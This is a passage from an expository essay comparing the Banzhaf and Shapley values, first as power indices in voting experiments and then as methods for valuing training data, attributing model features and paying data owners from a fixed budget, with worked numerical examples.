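The experiments provide little evidence on whether the normalized Banzhaf index or the Shapley–Shubik index predicts better, because the two coincide in most of the games that experimenters have used. With three voters, if nobody is a null player and two separate groups can never both win, then either all three must agree, any two can win, or one voter has a veto and needs one of the others. The indices differ only in the last case, where the veto holder's share differs by 8 points out of 120.

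Montero and colleagues had eight independent groups of subjects for that game, so their test can reject a forecast at the 10% level only if at least seven groups fall on the same side of it. The test rejected neither index's forecast over all ten rounds, but it rejected both over the last four. Switching from free to structured bargaining changed the veto player's average in the last rounds by 12 points, more than the difference between the two forecasts.

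The game [4; 2, 1, 1, 1] separates the two indices better. The first voter has a veto and needs two of the other three to win. Out of 120 points, the normalized Banzhaf index gives that voter 48 and the Shapley–Shubik index gives 60. Both forecasts might be too low, because veto players tend to get more as they gain experience. Without a veto, the gap between the indices is often small. In [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], for example, the largest voter's share is 64% under the Banzhaf index and 60% under Shapley–Shubik.

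The indices differ far more in companies such as Sun Life, but companies pay dividends in proportion to shares, so their shareholders do not vote on how to divide the money.

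## Ranking and paying contributors to machine-learning models

Machine learning has brought back the question of how to credit the members of a coalition. In *data valuation*, the players are the examples used to train a model, or the people who own them. In *feature attribution*, they are the inputs to a trained model, such as a loan applicant's income and age. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines a coalition's worth for both. In data valuation, it is typically the accuracy of a model trained only on the coalition's examples, and in feature attribution, it is the model's prediction when the other inputs are masked.

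Suppose A owns photographs of cats, and B and C each own photographs of dogs. The buyer tests a model on equal numbers of cats and dogs. A model trained on only one kind of animal gives the same answer every time and scores 50%, the same as guessing. A model trained on both kinds scores 90%, and a second set of dog photographs doesn't improve it. The gain over guessing is therefore 40 points for AB, AC and ABC, and zero for any other coalition. This is the game [3; 2, 1, 1] multiplied by 40.

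The simplest way to value data is to leave out one owner's data and see how far accuracy falls. This gives A 40 points and B and C nothing, because each dog collection makes the other unnecessary. The Banzhaf values are 30, 10 and 10 points, a total of 50, although accuracy rose by only 40. The Shapley values are 26⅔, 6⅔ and 6⅔, which add up to 40.

### Ranking data when training is noisy

Wang and Jia introduced the Banzhaf value to data valuation in *Data Banzhaf* (2022). Following earlier work by Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, they gave two reasons for not requiring the values to add up to the total. First, accuracy is usually not money, so the values need not add up to a particular sum. Second, many users need only the order of the values, for example to discard the worst examples, and multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change the order.

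Wang and Jia preferred the Banzhaf value because it ranks examples more consistently when training is noisy. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same examples produce a slightly different accuracy each time. Wang and Jia valued 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leaving out one example.

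Wang and Jia also proved that no semivalue has a larger *safety margin* than the Banzhaf value. The safety margin is the smallest error in the coalitions' worths that can reverse the order of two players, where the size of an error is the square root of the sum of its squares over all coalitions. The theorem covers only pairs in which coalitions of every size are worth, on average, at least some amount τ more with one player than with the other. By their formulas, with 20 players the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value.

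These figures are easier to interpret as an error per coalition. Twenty players form about a million coalitions, so a typical error of σ in each has a total size of 1,024σ. The Banzhaf order is safe if the typical error is below half of τ, while the Shapley order is safe only below about 1.3% of τ. Errors do the most harm in coalitions with a large weight, and the Shapley value gives a twentieth of its weight to the single coalition of all the other players, so one unlucky training run can shift it noticeably.

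The guarantee covers the worst possible errors, which Wang and Jia acknowledge may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. The theorem identifies the value that best protects the order of two players when all semivalues agree on that order. Semivalues can disagree when neither player is ahead at every coalition size, as with players 1 and 2 in the four-player game above, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the Banzhaf order for such pairs.

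A stable ranking can still be poor. Wang and Jia mislabeled a tenth of the examples in 13 datasets and checked how well each method found the errors. The Banzhaf value scored best on six datasets, but by my calculation from their results, its average score was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the Shapley value. When they used the values to decide how often a model should train on each example, the Banzhaf value came first or tied for first on 11 of the 13 datasets.

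Estimating the Banzhaf value also makes better use of each training run. A player's Banzhaf value is the average worth of the coalitions that include the player minus the average worth of those that do not. For A, this is 80% − 50% = 30 points. One random sample of coalitions can therefore be used to estimate every player's value, and Wang and Jia showed that no other semivalue they considered can be estimated in this way.

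### Later results

Wang and Jia studied errors in one measure of performance. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) examined how rankings change when the user switches to another reasonable measure. On several public datasets, the Banzhaf ranking changed less than those of the Shapley value and a related semivalue. On one of these datasets, about Titanic passengers, the performance measures agreed most about coalitions of intermediate size, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight.

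In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a majority vote of the k most similar training examples. In their game, a set of examples is worth 1 if it labels a test case correctly and 0 otherwise. An example with the right label can have swings, as a voter does, but one with the wrong label can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, so its value can be negative.

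Because only the k closest examples vote, Zhang and colleagues could count these cases without listing every coalition. For a simple majority vote with a fixed k, their method takes time almost proportional to the number of examples. Listing every coalition took more than ten hours with 30 examples, while the new method handled a million examples in that time. The existing exact methods for the Shapley value of the same game failed with 10,000 examples.

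The speed did not bring a clear gain in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most valuable examples first, accuracy fell fastest on many datasets if they ranked the examples by the Banzhaf or Shapley values of this game. When they added the most valuable examples first, all the game-theoretic methods did about equally well. A Shapley value based on the proportion of correct votes was much better at finding wrong labels. It gives credit for any correct vote, whereas the Banzhaf value here counts only votes that change the answer. Counting only those votes helped when the aim was to improve the model. Changing the labels of the examples with the lowest Banzhaf values raised accuracy substantially, while many of the wrong labels that the other method found were harmless.

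### A fair division or a ranking

Recent authors disagree about what the Banzhaf value is for, sometimes within one paper. Zhang and colleagues note that the raw values do not add up to the coalition's total value. They recommend rescaling to correct this, but add that a ranking does not need it. Later in the same paper, they introduce the Banzhaf value as a principled way to "distribute in a fair manner the total value generated by a coalition".

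Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, apply the Banzhaf value to networks whose links belong to different agents, where a coalition is worth the largest flow its links can carry. They present the value as one of the principles for distributing the total, despite having said that the agents' values do not add up to it. They also distinguish the value from the power index because the index is rescaled, but then train their model to predict values rescaled to add up to 1. The model can therefore predict an agent's share of influence but not how much flow the agent adds.

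Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, say that the Shapley value distributes a coalition's worth, while the Banzhaf value can serve as a ranking index. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, call the Shapley value the natural choice when the values must add up to the total, and the Banzhaf value more robust to noise. Their players are classifiers that vote on an answer, with ties worth 1/2. If two classifiers are right and one is wrong, their Banzhaf formula gives 1/2 to each right one and −1/4 to the wrong one. These values add up to 3/4, although the three classifiers together give the right answer and are worth 1.

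*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to choosing power indices for explaining models, gives another counterexample. A model has three inputs, and every set of inputs is worth 1 except the empty set, the first input alone and all three together, which are worth 0. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1/4 although the full set is worth 0. In a second game, every set is worth 1 except the empty set and the full set, which are worth 0. Each input adds 1 when it is alone and removes 1 when it joins the other two, so every Banzhaf value is 0. These values add up to the worth of the full set, but they don't show how much the inputs matter.

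Naudot and colleagues conclude that the right index depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which inputs affect a model's prediction most can use the Banzhaf value, as long as they don't read the values as shares of the prediction.

### Paying owners from a fixed budget

Wang and Jia's two reasons for dropping the adding-up requirement do not cover payment, although their paper mentions "creating economic incentives for data sharing" as a use of data valuation. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) also mentions data markets as a use. A ranking that puts A first and B and C level does not determine how much each is paid, since 100 could be divided into 60, 20 and 20 or into 90, 5 and 5.

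Suppose the buyer of the animal photographs has 100 to spend on the gain of 40 points and so offers 2.50 a point. Paying that rate on the Banzhaf values would cost 125, more than the buyer has. The buyer can instead rescale the Banzhaf values to total 100, which pays A 60, or use the Shapley value, which pays A 66⅔.

The gap between the Banzhaf and Shapley values can be much larger when many owners have similar data. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), a paper on discarding unneeded training data, considers groups of examples in which any one member is enough to supply the whole group's contribution, u. In a group of m, each example has a Banzhaf value of u/2^(m−1) and a Shapley value of u/m.

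Suppose a speech model earns 100, half from Welsh recordings and half from English ones. One person owns all the Welsh recordings. Ten people each own a collection of English recordings, and any one of them is enough to earn the English half.

| Rule | Welsh owner | Each English owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 50 | 0.1 | 51 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 98.1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 5 | 100 |

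The low Banzhaf values help someone decide which recordings to delete, since any one English collection is expendable. As payments, the rescaled values give 2 of the 100 to the people who supplied half of it. Ten competing sellers might also get little in a market, but then the Welsh owner's share should depend on bargaining with the buyer, which the formula does not describe.

Rescaling Banzhaf values can also destroy their advantage over Shapley values under noise. Suppose ten owners with interchangeable data earn 100 together but nothing if any of them is missing, and each coalition's measured worth has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two owners' values should be zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.24 for Shapley values and 0.09 for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf values add up to only about 2, so paying out 100 means multiplying them by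 about 51, which raises the standard deviation of the difference to about 4.5. Two owners who each deserve 10 could easily receive 7 and 13.

Payments also give people a reason to manipulate the data. Zhang and colleagues worry that sellers will add worthless examples to collect a share of the money. In an illustration, the added examples had random labels and lay far from the test cases. They took more than a quarter of the Shapley total from the original examples, but their Banzhaf values were all zero. This is a good argument for using the Banzhaf value in a data market. Distant examples matter only when few closer ones are present, and the Banzhaf value gives such small coalitions almost no weight.

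Neither the Banzhaf nor the Shapley value removes the need to check for copies. Suppose there are only two English owners, so that under either rule the Welsh owner has a value of 50 and each English owner has 25. One English owner then registers a copy of the same recordings under another name. The copier's combined Banzhaf value stays at 25, but the other English owner's halves to 12.5, and the total falls to 87.5. After rescaling to 100, the copier gets 28.6, the other English owner 14.3 and the Welsh owner 57.1. Under the Shapley value the copier gets more, 33.3, but the Welsh owner still gets 50.

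Rescaling can also fail because the Banzhaf values can all be zero. Suppose three owners label their data by conflicting conventions, so that each collection alone raises accuracy by 20 points, but any two together, or all three, raise it by only 10. Every owner's Banzhaf value is then 0, and no multiplier can turn these values into a division of the money. The Shapley value gives each owner a third. However, it can also be hard to use for payments, since it gives a negative value to the classifier that votes wrongly in the example from Sarpe and colleagues, and few sellers would agree to pay for having taken part.

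Wang and Jia's experiment gives a reason not to pay for individual examples by the Shapley value, because the order of the payments would change with almost every training run. But there are usually far fewer owners than examples. Ten owners form only 1,024 coalitions, so a buyer could train a model several times on each, average the results to reduce the noise, and divide the budget by the Shapley value. The Banzhaf ranking would be more useful before that, for deciding which examples to leave out.
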